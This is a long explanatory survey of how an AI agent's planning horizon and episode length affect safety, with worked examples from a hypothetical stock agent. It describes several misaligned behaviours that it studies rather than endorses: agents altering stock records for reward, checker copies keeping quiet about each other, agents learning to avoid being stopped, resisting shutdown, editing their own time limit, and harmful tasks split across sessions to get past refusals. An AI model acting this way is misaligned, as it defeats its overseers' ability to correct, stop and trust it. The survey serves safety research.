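One attempted remedy was to move each agent to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another agent benefited from its patience. In the simple tests, this reduced cooperation to nearly the original level, although up to 20% remained with ten agents and the shortest interval. It did not work well on the simulated news site.

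An owner could create the same incentive without meaning to. Suppose a grocery chain trains a stock agent in each branch on each evening's profit alone, and every month copies the agents from its most profitable branches to its least profitable ones. An agent that happens to leave its shelves well stocked will tend to spread, even though its own training gives it no credit for this. The effect requires something to carry over from one episode to the next, as a shop's stock does. An Atari game starts afresh each time, so the bandit that Badia and colleagues used could not favor a policy for what it left behind.

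Nobody appears to have replicated the tests directly. *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, a follow-up proposal from one of the researchers, suggests training a language model on the same game at γ = 0 and treating persistent cooperation as a serious warning. The result could be hard to interpret, because a model might cooperate by imitating far-sighted people in its training text, or defect because it recognizes a published test. One suggestion is to run the game in an invented language.

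Some developers now deliberately reward language models for actions that improve their later attempts. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) describes training in which an agent makes several attempts in a row, and a cross-episode discount factor gives early attempts credit for the success of later ones. The purpose is harmless, since an agent that explores on its first attempt can do better on its second. But with a cross-episode factor above 0.1, an agent would also learn not to press the button in *Open Problems with Myopia*. It would thus learn to give up reward now for more reward later, which deception requires.

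### Where the episode ends

In most reinforcement learning, the environment determines when an episode ends. A language model ends its own episode by producing a marker that closes its response, so the episode's length "emerges from the model's own policy" (*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, 2026). Designers can still set a limit. One method gives no reward to responses that exceed the limit, and lowers it from one round of training to the next.

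Episode length matters more for an agent that acts in the world during its episode than for a model that answers a question and stops, where a longer episode means little more than a longer answer. If the stock agent earned €1 a day for as long as it kept a job open, it would collect €90 over a quarter and €365 over a year, so it would have a reason never to finish. BoMAI's fixed maximum episode length rules this out.

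People can also end an episode, and how training treats the stop affects what the agent learns. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), an expert could stop an agent that was going wrong. When training treated a stop as the true end of the episode, the agent learned to avoid being stopped above all else, and its success rate collapsed. This happened even though the reward for interventions was set to zero, because a stop meant losing all the rewards that would have followed. The researchers solved the problem by letting the algorithm keep estimating future reward from the point where the expert stepped in. The problem grows with the length of the episode, because an agent with more time left loses more when it is stopped.

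The length of an episode matters most for a model that has come to pursue reward itself. In July 2026, OpenAI described this reward-seeking as acting on what the model believes its grader rewards. The grader may be a reward model, a test or a monitor. A good grade may be the model's final goal or a means of protecting some other goal. The end of the episode limits the model's goal only in the first case.

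*Fitness-Seekers*, a January 2026 essay from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, points out that the actions that share a reward need not match a single conversation or work session. If the owner gives the stock agent a separate reward for admitting mistakes in its orders, the admission is its own episode. If thirty evening sessions receive one joint score, the whole month is one episode.

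Redwood Research argues that the danger depends on how long a reward-seeking model thinks its episode is once it has the means to do harm. A model that expects its reward as soon as it has finished one small task has almost no time to take control from people first. If it regards its entire deployment as one episode, taking control becomes a much more plausible way to get a high reward. The supplier contract, which costs €100 tonight and earns €5 on each later day, shows how the calculation changes. Without discounting, it is worth this much to the agent:

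| What the agent treats as one episode | Value of the contract |
|---|---|
| One evening | −€100 |
| One week | −€70 |
| A 90-day quarter | +€345 |
| A two-year deployment | +€3,545 |

No engineer directly sets the length of what a model treats as its episode. Once the model is in use, it may receive no reward, so this length depends on what it learned earlier. Redwood Research considers the model's behavior in that situation ambiguous. It might act as though it were still in training, or developers might continue training it during use. Training on longer stretches of work presumably makes the model more likely to treat its episode as long. *Connect the Dots* (2026) reports training models for long periods of service on sequences of tasks in the same environment. In one experiment, the average reward rose from 0.18 to 0.45 on the first task and from 0.28 to 0.76 on the fourth, so the models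 had become better at using what they learned from earlier tasks.

A longer episode also changes how copies of a model treat each other. Suppose a second copy of the stock agent's model checks its orders. If the checker maximizes only its own reward, it gains by reporting a suspicious order. If both copies share one score for the year, a report may hurt the checker as much as the agent, so the checker has a reason to keep quiet. A longer episode also gives the agent more reason to hide a trick. An agent whose episode ends tonight loses nothing if the owner discovers the trick tomorrow, so it has less reason to hide it and is easier to catch.

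A short episode limits a model's aims only if nobody can change its reward later. In BoMAI's sealed room, all the rewards are final before the door opens. In ordinary use, someone could go back next year and change the score for tonight's order. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) extends this concern to the distant future. Whoever eventually holds power, whether a person or an AI, could easily reward the models that had helped them get it. They could also run simulations in which a model that helps them gets its reward immediately. A model that took this possibility seriously might work against its developers even if it cared only about the reward for its current action and no one had ever contacted it.

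Redwood Research calls this plausible but quite uncertain. The model would have to act without any promise of reward, and guess which of many possible future powers could reward it. A model might also ignore any reward that arrives years later. One proposed precaution for models used as monitors is to delete the records of their work, so that nobody can later reward a particular decision.

### The length of a step

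MONA's protection depends on who decides how long a step is. If the stockroom's owner limits a step to ten of the agent's moves, the honest job fits into one step, but the tampering takes three. The first of those three steps earns −0.10 plus whatever approval the overseer gives after watching the agent alter the stock record, so one-step training will not reinforce it.

If the agent decides how many moves make up a step, it can submit all 25 at once. The immediate reward is then 1.75, and one-step training credits the agent with all of it. The only remaining safeguard is the overseer, who has to notice the altered record among the 25 moves. Training will also teach the agent to prefer large bundles, because the honest bundle of ten earns only 0.90. Per-decision discounting has the same weakness. A language-model agent chooses the size of its step whenever it decides between running a single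 command and writing a script that will place orders for a month.

*Fitness-Seekers* considers a model that cares only about how strongly training will reinforce its current action. Redwood Research thinks such a model might be safer than one that cares about the whole episode, because taking over the world in one action would be nearly impossible. MONA makes such models more likely but does not guarantee them.

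But an agent that cares only about its current action isn't necessarily short-sighted, because ordinary training reinforces each action with the rewards that follow it. Developers usually give a language model a single reward at the end of the episode. Without discounting, that reward counts in full for every action. A model that cares only about its current action will therefore do whatever raises the final reward, just like a model that cares about the whole episode. Its horizon is short only if training cuts off later rewards, as MONA does.

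Redwood Research suggests taking advantage of this. Developers could train a model with MONA and then tell it that the overseer's approval no longer counts, so that in use it works toward the final reward with every action. The model would be as useful as one with ordinary training, and it might still find it harder to conspire across steps. Suppose it needed to cooperate across several steps to seize control of the reward. Once it had succeeded at the last step, it would gain nothing by rewarding the earlier ones, so at those earlier steps it would have little reason to help. Redwood Research doesn't put much trust in this protection, because the model would give up almost nothing at the last step by sharing the reward. To get the extra usefulness, the developers would also have lengthened the horizon from one step to the whole task.

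### Handing work to something longer-lived

An agent that counts only tonight's reward can still start a program that runs for years. Suppose the owner offers the stock agent a bonus for automating the ordering, and the agent sets up a second program with the standing instruction to increase the shop's profits. At γ = 0, the agent's own horizon is still a single evening, so it has no reason to avoid this.

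The same thing can happen without a bonus or a deliberate choice. In *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, Redwood Research doubts that models whose main motive is to do well in training and tests will keep that motive during long use. One session might adopt a long-term goal by chance, or because someone gave it a very ambitious task. Another might cover up a mistake and then need to keep covering it up. A model that finds no reward to pursue might think about what it wants instead, with unpredictable results. The new goal could then spread to other sessions through memory files, shared conversations or further training.

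Long-term goals have an advantage in this process. A session with a goal for next year has a reason to leave instructions for later sessions, while a session aiming for a good score tonight has no reason to leave any or to delete the ones it finds. A long-term goal may therefore take hold even if sessions rarely write one down. Nijkamp and colleagues' ten-day project used 649 sessions, including sub-agent sessions. If one session in a thousand wrote a lasting goal of its own into the shared files, a project of that size would have about a 48% chance of acquiring one. That rate is invented, and there is no good estimate of the real one. Redwood Research cites the period when the chatbot Grok often called itself "Mecha-Hitler" on X as an example of a trait that spread in a similar way, though that trait was a persona and not a plan.

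When an agent splits a large task into small ones and gives each to a sub-agent with its own reward, the sub-agents have shorter horizons than the agent that created them. Redwood Research suggests that an AI company could ask many sub-agents for small improvements, each within a limited budget, instead of asking one system to advance AI in general. The drawback is that the sub-agents have less reason to cooperate, much like departments in a bureaucracy.

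### Where the arguments survive

The safety arguments lose little force if the agent chooses only its lookahead depth and its preference horizon stays short. Suppose the stockroom agent gives no weight to rewards after step 20. It may simulate 100 steps and discover that tampering would earn 1.75, but it still values tampering at −0.20 and honest work at 0.90. Letting the agent choose its depth also helps the owner, because an agent limited to five steps would never have found the honest route.

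This holds only if the harmful plan pays off after the cutoff. If the agent could alter the record and collect both points by step 18, tampering would earn 1.82 within its horizon, and deeper simulation would help it find that plan. More foresight can also make an agent better at getting an undeserved reward tonight, for example by predicting which explanation the owner will believe.

An agent can also safely choose its horizon from a short list if people set the longest option and score each one on its short-run results. A cap of 20 steps keeps the agent from choosing the horizon at which it would tamper. If the designers misjudge the danger and include 30 steps, the score is a second safeguard. Over the first 20 steps of the job, the horizons of 5, 15 and 30 steps earn −0.20, 0.90 and −0.20, so the selector still chooses 15. But the selector will also reject the horizons needed for honest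 work that takes longer than 20 steps.

A short-run score is not enough to compare horizons fairly if the agent's earlier actions affect it. The population-based training in Krueger and colleagues' experiments scored agents on their reward from a single step and still favored the patient ones, because their past cooperation had raised that reward. A fair comparison needs each horizon to start from the same conditions. The stockroom job meets this condition if every trial begins with an honest record, but a shop in continuous operation does not.

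Letting an agent shorten its episode or its steps, within limits people set, is less risky than letting it lengthen them. The main exception is an agent close to running out of budget, because it may gamble.

### Whether there was much to lose

Someone who never trusted myopia could reply that letting an agent choose its own horizon adds little danger, because a fixed short horizon gave little assurance in the first place. A short optimization horizon doesn't guarantee a short preference horizon, an overseer's approval can reintroduce long-run results into what the agent optimizes for, and an agent can do harm in a single evening.

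The experiments only partly support this. Krueger and colleagues' basic agents behaved as intended at γ = 0 until the outer loop was added, and MONA kept a coding agent from writing trivial tests when ordinary training with the same rewards did not. In both cases, a short horizon had been preventing unwanted behaviour. The Q-learning agent supports the sceptics, because it acted as though the future mattered even with γ = 0 and no outer loop.

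The size of the loss also depends on how capable the system is. Redwood Research considers models that care only about the current episode notably safer than models with long-term goals, because they want less, don't automatically side with other copies, and tend to reveal their motives. Each of these advantages shrinks as the episode gets longer. But Redwood Research agrees with the sceptics that far more capable systems might find taking control the most reliable way to secure even a small, immediate reward. A short horizon is therefore most useful for systems that could do serious harm over several weeks but not in a day.

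The sceptical reply fails for MONA because the protection comes from the limit on each step, and an agent that sets its own steps can remove that limit. The reply is strongest where an agent passes its work on. Fixing γ at 0 never prevented the stock agent from setting up a far-sighted program, so the owner has to control what the agent may create and store, whoever chooses the horizon.

Language models are a harder case because nobody has shown what their preference horizons are. Developers have never had a reliable way to limit how far ahead a model's preferences extend, so letting it plan as far ahead as it likes doesn't remove such a limit. Developers do decide how many sessions share a score and when that score becomes final, and they would lose this limit if the model gained influence over those decisions.

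## Ways to limit the choice of horizon

People can limit an agent's choice of horizon through its training, its preferences, the systems around it or the law. Limits set through training or preferences work only if the agent learns what its designers intended. A timer that shuts the agent down works even if the agent learned something else, but it limits only how long the agent runs. The agent can still value results that come after the shutdown.

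### Caps, approval and prices in training

The simplest limit is a short list of permitted horizons from which the agent, or its horizon selector, may choose freely. In the stockroom, a list that ended at 15 steps would prevent the tampering, but it would also prevent any honest work that takes longer.

Researchers use such caps routinely. Badia and colleagues capped γ, and Liu and colleagues capped the number of simulated steps, but their aim was to improve performance or save computing time. Nobody appears to have tested a capped menu as a safety measure. The nearest evidence comes from the camera gridworld, where designers fixed the horizon and agents with longer horizons were more likely to block the camera. A cap fails if it applies to the wrong quantity. A language model has no γ to cap, and capping γ at 0.9 achieves little if an agent discounts per decision and chooses how long each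 decision lasts.

A more flexible limit would let the agent propose a horizon, which an overseer approves or rejects before the work starts. The selector would be trained only on this approval, not on later results, so training would give it no reason to propose long horizons just because they lead to better results. This would extend MONA's method to the choice of horizon, which M-step myopia leaves to the designer. Suppose the stock agent asks to plan 21 days ahead because of a holiday in three weeks. The owner knows that the supplier needs two weeks' notice, and approves. If the agent asks to plan 90 days ahead to clear the stockroom, the owner refuses.

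This is only a proposal, and it has weak points. The owner approves a plan's length without knowing its content, so approving 30 steps for an honest job also allows a 25-step trick. The agent could learn to write persuasive requests. If the owner starts approving whichever horizons earned the most last month, long-run results will influence training again, as they did with results-based approval in the loan experiment. Even a careful owner has to spend time on each request and will reject some worthwhile long plans.

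Designers can also let the agent choose any horizon but deduct points for each extra step. Harb and colleagues' deliberation cost instead penalizes each new decision, which favors longer commitments. Developers have tested several length penalties on language-model agents to make them more efficient. *WebSeer* (2025) trains a search agent with no penalty for output up to a set length. Beyond that, the penalty rises steadily to 1 point at a hard limit. A correct answer earns at most 1 point, and less with each attempt to submit it, so an answer over the limit can't score above zero. *SimRec* (2026) trains a recommendation agent with a penalty for redundant or overly long conversations.

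A discount factor can also penalize long runs. *ProCredit* (2026), which describes a training method for language-model agents, calls this a "length tax". A turn that changes nothing still delays every later reward, so a long successful run earns less credit than a short one. With a discount factor of 0.95, ten such turns would cut the value of later rewards by 40%. In the experiments, discounting shortened the agents' runs at all three levels of task difficulty.

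These results show that agents respond to a price on the length of a run or an answer. They don't show that a price prevents harm. In the stockroom, a price of 0.10 points per step of horizon would give the right choice:

| Horizon | What the agent does | Total reward | Reward after the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | Finishes nothing | −0.50 | −1.00 |
| 15 steps | Clears the goods honestly | 0.90 | −0.60 |
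| 30 steps | Alters the record first | 1.75 | −1.25 |

Any penalty between about 0.06 and 0.14 has the same effect. A lower penalty leads the selector to choose 30 steps, and a higher one leads it to choose 5. The owner therefore needs to know roughly how many points tampering would earn. If it earned 3.70, only a penalty above about 0.17 would deter it, and the selector would then choose 5 steps and get no work done. A cap avoids this problem because no reward can outweigh it.

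Penalizing planning can also hide it instead of reducing it. When Paglieri and colleagues penalized an agent for each token of a written plan, it wrote less but scored about the same.

### Preferences only between runs of the same length

A different approach is to remove the agent's reason to lengthen its run. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to satisfy a condition named Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, up to its shutdown. The condition has two parts:

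1. The agent has a preference between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
2. The agent has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

Thornley defines preference by behavior. An agent prefers X to Y if it always picks X when it can have either, and it has no preference if it picks between them at random. Suppose the stock agent can have a 30-day run with €900 profit, a 30-day run with €1,000, or a 60-day run with €1,500. Under POST, it always picks the €1,000 run over the €900 run, but it picks at random between either 30-day run and the 60-day run.

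No single scale of value can represent these preferences, because the 60-day run would need the same value as two runs whose values differ from each other. Economists call such preferences incomplete. Thornley wants agents to have them because if an agent ranked runs on a single scale and valued a short run and a long one exactly equally, the slightest improvement to the long one would give it a reason to resist shutdown.

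Real agents rarely know how long they will run, so their actions only make some run lengths more likely than others. Thornley argues that a competent agent won't give anything up to shift the odds among outcomes when it has no preference between them, just as someone happy with any flavor of ice cream wouldn't bribe the seller to rig the wheel that picks the flavor. Thornley combines this assumption with POST and a few other conditions to prove that the agent is neutral, meaning it never gives anything up to make one run length more likely than another.

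One example is an agent that cares only about making paperclips and knows that people want to shut it down. Resisting costs it one paperclip but makes a longer run more likely:

| | If shutdown comes early | If shutdown comes late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (90% likely) | 3 paperclips (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (10% likely) | 2 paperclips (90% likely) | 1.8 |

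An agent that maximizes expected paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares its options separately at each of the two possible trajectory lengths, and it allows shutdown because doing so is better at both. The argument works even though the agent has a bad goal, but it doesn't cover cases where resisting has no downside for the agent.

POST leaves a neutral agent free to plan as far ahead as it likes and to value distant results. Thornley shows that, under one further condition, such an agent maximizes its expected results while ignoring how likely each run length is. Suppose the stock agent might run for 10 or 100 more days after buying the €100 freezer. The freezer loses €50 over 10 days and gains €400 over 100, so the agent buys it. But it would not pay even €1 to make the longer run more likely, because that would leave it €1 poorer at both lengths.

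To train such an agent, designers have to make it choose at random between run lengths and then do well at whichever length it picks. Thornley outlined a way to do this in an earlier online post, *The Shutdown Problem*. The agent repeats the same task many times without remembering its earlier choices, and it earns less if it keeps choosing the same length. In the experiments, the task is to collect coins on a small grid, and the reward for a coin in round i is

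λ^(a − (i−1)/k) · c/m

Here c is the coin's value and m is the largest total the agent could collect in a run of the length it chose. There are k available lengths, a is the number of times the agent has already chosen this one, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Dividing by m makes the best short run worth as much as the best long one. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that chose the same length 32 times in a row would earn about 20% of the basic reward in the last round. Because the agent can't remember its choices, it can't deliberately alternate, and its best policy is to pick each length with equal probability.

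In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024), Thornley, Roman and colleagues tested the method on simple agents that each learned a single grid. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026), Cullen, Garland and colleagues trained neural networks on many grids and tested them on new ones. On each grid, the agent could press a button to delay its shutdown. The team also trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on multiple-choice versions of the task.

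In the results, usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collected, given the length it chose. Neutrality is 0 for an agent that always picks the same length and 1 for an agent that picks two lengths equally often.

| Agent | Usefulness, ordinary reward | Usefulness, new reward | Neutrality, ordinary reward | Neutrality, new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, PPO algorithm | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.75 |
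| Neural network, A2C algorithm | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.77 |
| Language model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.97 |

The new reward made the neural networks both more useful and more neutral on unseen grids. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random reduced overfitting.

A further test, closer to real shutdown resistance, used 100 prompts that gave the language model a chance to influence a human overseer. Doing so offered a higher expected reward but reduced oversight, while the alternative did better at any given length. The model with ordinary training influenced the overseer 91% of the time, compared with 47% for the model with the new reward. This is a large improvement, but a neutral agent in Thornley's sense would never have influenced the overseer, and 47% is about what one would expect from choosing at random. Cullen and colleagues leave proper tests of neutrality under uncertainty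 to future work. *ShutdownMod* (2026), a testing tool that Thornley helped develop, inserts shutdown requests into recorded runs of AI agents and could make such tests more realistic.

The main drawback is lost performance. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, compares a neutral agent to a tax dodger who reasons that, jailed or not, they will be better off if they haven't paid. The tax dodger ignores that not paying makes jail more likely, just as the neutral agent ignores that pressing the button would give it time to collect more coins. The agent keeps choosing at random however many coins the longer run offers, so the loss has no upper limit. The usefulness score doesn't include this loss, because it compares the agent only with the best possible run of the same length.

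Thornley answers a similar comparison by pointing out that such reasoning is a mistake only for an agent that prefers the outcome it is making less likely, and that a neutral agent doesn't prefer the longer run. This defends the agent's rationality, but the owner still loses the coins.

Thorstad also questions whether such limits are worth their drawbacks, since arguments that AI would resist shutdown in a catastrophe rest on unproven assumptions. In one experiment, the three most capable of thirteen models resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials while solving math problems, but clearer instructions eliminated or nearly eliminated the resistance.

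An agent might also abandon POST by itself. An agent with incomplete preferences can make a series of trades and end up paying for something it could have had for free, which might give it a reason to complete its preferences. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid such losses by sticking to a plan. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that training an agent to satisfy POST reliably may be as hard as aligning it. Thornley expects the training to be easier than alignment, because people can observe the length of a run and reward it accurately. POST also covers only the agent's own run. A neutral stock agent could still set up a second program to keep ordering after its own shutdown, and nothing in POST would make that program neutral.

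### Caps and leases from outside

Caps that the surrounding software enforces don't depend on the agent's preferences. Within these caps, the agent may still choose how to work and how far ahead to plan.

| What the owner fixes | What it protects against | How it can fail | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 actions per job | Long chains of unchecked actions | One action runs a script that places a month of orders | Longer jobs stay unfinished |
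| Two hours per evening | Work that continues unnoticed | A program that the agent started keeps running | A slow supplier can hold up honest work |
| No notes between sessions | Goals that pass from one session to the next | The agent leaves a message in the stock record | The agent has to relearn the shop each evening |
| Three sub-agents | Work that spreads beyond the owner's view | Each sub-agent starts three more | Less work gets done in parallel |

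If each agent may take 50 actions and start three sub-agents with the same limits, four generations of sub-agents bring the total to 6,050 actions. The owner can prevent this by making all the agents draw on one budget, but that doesn't make the group safe. *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) argues that agents that are safe alone can be unsafe together. It cites an experiment in which language models refused 88% to 96% of harmful tasks, but only 6% to 17% when the researchers split the tasks into harmless-looking parts and gave each part to a separate session.

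A lease is a cap that a person can renew. The owner might let the stock agent run until Sunday night, after which it stops unless the owner extends the lease. Stopping has to be the default so that the agent doesn't keep running if the owner forgets or falls ill. Shorter leases take more of the owner's attention. In Nijkamp and colleagues' ten-day project, a person checked in about once a day, so one-day leases would have added little work. One-hour leases would have required about 240 renewals, and few people would read the 200th request as carefully as the first.

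*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) discusses a similar arrangement for systems that modify themselves. The system halts after each change and resumes only once it has passed a new check. If it keeps working during the check, an unchecked version is in control meanwhile.

A good record at each renewal doesn't guarantee that a system is safe either. Gumbau Mezquita describes a system that changes at every stage. At stage 5 it handles cases 0 to 5 correctly but fails on case 6, and at stage 6 it handles case 6 but fails on case 7. If the testers add one case per stage, the system passes every test even though it is unsafe at every stage.

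A lease also gives an agent that values later profit a reason to flatter or mislead whoever renews it. An agent that satisfied POST would have no reason to do this if doing so meant giving anything up, so the two limits could support each other.

### What a time limit does for checking

Two papers from November 2026 help explain why bounding an agent's run makes its behavior possible to check, and why the check stays slow. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines a gatekeeper deciding whether a program will ever do something forbidden, such as opening a safe. One program checks each even number above 2 and opens the safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. This program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, so the gatekeeper would have to settle the conjecture to approve it. Watching the program could reveal a violation but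 could never prove that none will come. Pérez-Acle shows that no method can confirm every safe program without also approving some unsafe ones.

If every program must stop after T steps, the gatekeeper can run it for T steps in a sealed test environment and see what happens. Pérez-Acle proves that no method that is always right can be much faster. The proof uses a program that obtains the gatekeeper's verdict on itself and then does the opposite, so any verdict that arrives before the program's time runs out is wrong.

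Franco and Gershenson study an agent that repeatedly has a computer run a program and adds the result to its context. They set a time limit for each program and limit the context to L entries, none larger than B. The agent can then be in at most (B + 3)ᴸ situations, so it must eventually stop or return to an earlier one and repeat itself forever. Following the agent until then is enough to check everything it will ever do. If any one of the three bounds is missing, no general method can determine whether the agent is safe.

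With L = 10 and B = 97, there are 10²⁰ situations, which would take more than 3,000 years to check at a billion per second. In the worst case, a checker that can only observe the agent's responses needs nearly as many observations as there are situations. Even for a checker that can read the agent's code, the problem is PSPACE-complete, so it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Most computer scientists expect that no fast method exists for such problems.

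These are worst cases. In Pérez-Acle's simulations of random programs, a short test usually gave the right answer, but an agent trying to pass the check doesn't behave like a random program.

A shop is harder to check than a single program because the agent's behavior also depends on its customers. If each day's sales can take any of ten values, a three-day run has 1,000 possible histories and a thirty-day run has 10³⁰. Checking a shorter run therefore takes much less work, even when a complete check is impossible.

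Pérez-Acle also points out that a gatekeeper needs only a checkable list that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse, so it doesn't have to classify every program. The stock agent's owner, for example, could accept only programs that place one order of up to €200 and then stop. The owner would reject many harmless programs but could check each accepted one quickly.

### Why the clock must lie outside the agent

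A check that covers a program's first T steps is useful only if something stops the program at step T. Franco and Gershenson describe programs that waste time until the limit has passed and then do what they were built to do. Such a program passes the check and does no harm if a timer stops it at step T, but it can do harm on a computer without a timer.

If the agent can edit the file that records its remaining time, it can choose how long it runs. Suppose a stock agent with γ = 0.99 expects to earn €5 on every later day. Those earnings are worth €495 to it tonight, so it would give up nearly that much to reset its remaining time. A limit written only into the agent's instructions also depends on the agent, because it works only if the agent follows them.

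A timer is also much simpler than a checker. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right needs about as much memory as the programs it judges. A timer only has to count, so it can run on a separate device that the agent can't reach.

A model's scripts, sub-agents and standing orders may continue after the model stops, so the timer should also cancel the passwords and payment rights they use. The shop's bank could enforce this by refusing any payment after the lease ends. Shah and colleagues similarly recommend treating AI systems in general as untrusted insiders, with access controls and monitoring to limit the harm a system could do if its training has failed.

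The timer also needs to override anything that restarts the agent. In Nijkamp and colleagues' project, the harness controlled the timing, but it was designed to keep the work going, and a watchdog program restarted the agent after crashes. During training, an agent that loses all its later rewards whenever the timer stops it may learn to avoid being stopped, as agents did in the experiments with human interventions.

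### Limits in law

Some researchers want governments to set limits on long-horizon agents. In 2024, Michael Cohen, who led the BoMAI paper, and his colleagues argued in *Science* that regulators should not permit anyone to develop dangerously capable "long-term planning agents". *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) describes these as agents that can plan over long periods far more effectively than people. Cohen and his colleagues feared that such an agent would deceive people and escape their control to reach its goals.

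The proposed ban would not restrict shorter-horizon agents, but it would give up whatever good a capable long-term planner might do. The horizon determines which kind of agent the ban covers. According to Osogami, though, the only specific test proposed for dangerous capability is the amount of computing used in training.

Osogami considers that test inadequate, because much of an agent's planning ability now comes from computation it does while running. Measuring that computation instead would be hard, since agents can store results for later, share them or work in parallel. Osogami therefore proposes regulating agents by how many actions they take in a row without human involvement. Regulators can count actions more easily than they can judge the state of the world or read an agent's goals.

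In the simplest version, regulators permit runs of T actions once they know that runs of up to T − 1 actions carry very low risk. For example, an agent with a good record on runs of 99 actions could move on to runs of 100. Within that limit, it could choose its own plans and how far ahead to look.

The rule relies on each extra action adding very little risk, but small risks add up. If an agent extended its horizon from 100 to 1,000 actions one at a time, and each extra action raised the chance of a catastrophe by one in 100,000, the total increase would be about 0.9 percentage points. The rule also needs a definition of an action, or agents will bundle many into one. Counting actions doesn't limit how long a plan lasts, either. A stock agent that acts once a week could pursue a plan for almost two years within 100 actions, while an agent that clicks through web pages might use up 100 actions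 in a few minutes.

None of the rules that Osogami reviews uses a planning horizon as a criterion. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, whether the model is used to answer one question or to run a shop for a year. A 2023 US executive order also relied on training compute until President Trump repealed it. The review dates from 2025, so a newer law could use a planning horizon, but none seems to have become widely known by late 2026.

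## How to find out what horizon an agent is using

A limit on an agent's horizon is of little use if nobody can tell when the agent exceeds it. A language model has no discount factor (γ) that an auditor can read, and METR's time horizons don't measure how far ahead a model plans. The auditor has to infer the horizon from the model's choices, its internal activity, its response to changed beliefs, or the records of its work.

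### Inferring the horizon from choices

Economists measure people's patience by offering them a smaller reward soon or a larger one later, and adjusting the amounts until they have no preference. An auditor can do the same with an agent. Suppose an agent is indifferent between 100 points now and 150 points in ten steps. If it discounts by a constant γ, then

100 = 150 · γ¹⁰, so γ = (100/150)^(1/10) ≈ 0.96

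and its effective horizon is about 25 steps.

The assumption of a constant γ does most of the work here. The agent's answer shows only that a reward ten steps away has two-thirds of the weight of an immediate one. Several kinds of agent would give that answer, and they would differ sharply at longer delays:

| Possible explanation | Amount in 20 steps that matches 100 now | Amount in 50 steps that matches 100 now |
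|---|---|---|
| Constant γ of 0.96 | 225 | 759 |
| Hyperbolic discounting, with weights of 1/(1 + 0.05t) | 200 | 350 |
| No discounting, but a one-in-three doubt that a later reward will come | 150 | 150 |
| Constant γ of 0.96 with a hard cutoff after step 12 | No amount | No amount |

If the agent takes the 100 points, the auditor learns even less. Its γ may be anything below 0.96, it may ignore everything from step 10 on, or it may estimate that the later reward has less than a two-thirds chance of arriving.

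Asking the agent about several delays separates most of these explanations. It can't separate a γ of 0.96 from a 4% chance at every step that the process will end, because both lead to the same choices. To tell those two apart, the auditor has to change how much the agent doubts that the later reward will arrive, for example by placing it in an account that the agent can check, and see whether the agent becomes more patient. An agent also looks impatient if it can use a reward to earn more. If the stock agent can turn €100 of stock into €150 in ten days, it will want the money now however much it values the future.

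An auditor who watches an agent instead of offering it set choices may not know its goal either. A stock agent that buys the freezer may value profits a hundred days ahead, or it may have a γ of 0 and receive an immediate reward for owning freezers. Inverse reinforcement learning is the study of inferring an agent's reward from its behavior. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines how much of the reward it can recover under different kinds of discounting, including hyperbolic weights and a hard cutoff.

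They proved that even unlimited observation of an agent doesn't pin down its reward well enough to predict what it would do with a different discount function. This holds in nearly every environment with episodes of limited length, provided the two discount functions give different weights to the next step. Two hard cutoffs, such as 10 and 50 steps, both give the next step full weight, and for such pairs they proved only that the problem arises in some environments. So if the owner has to infer the stock agent's goals from its orders, years of records at γ = 0.9 won't be enough to predict what it would order at 0.99.

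Behavior also depends on how an agent deals with its own inconsistency. In an example from Skalse and Abate, an agent with hyperbolic discounting can buy a gym membership (−1), then exercise (−16), then enjoy the benefits (+30). At the start, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, but once the agent has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1. An agent that sticks to its first plan buys the membership and exercises. A naive agent buys the membership but doesn't exercise. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would quit, so it never buys the membership. An auditor could easily mistake it for an agent that doesn't value the benefits.

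Inferring an agent's reward from its behavior is harder when its discount factor is also unknown. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of doctors who differ in how soon they take patients off a ventilator, perhaps because they share a goal but look different distances ahead. The paper shows that, for one common inference method, if the assumed discount factors are wrong, either no reward explains the behavior, which exposes the mistake, or a single reward explains it but may be false.

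Comparing several agents helps identify their horizons. In experiments with more than two agents that shared a reward but had different horizons, Yao and colleagues found that only a small range of discount factors fitted all the agents' behavior. An auditor could try this by prompting copies of one language model to use different horizons, but would need to know that the prompts changed the horizon without changing the goal.

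### How patient language models appear to be

*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) gave twelve language models eight questions, each a choice between two payments. The later payment was always 20 cents in four weeks. The earlier one came after one week and fell from 20 cents to 13 over the eight questions. Each model had to name the first question at which it would wait for the later payment. The researchers converted that answer into a discount factor between 0.62 and 0.95, so the factors for two answers could differ by at most 0.33.

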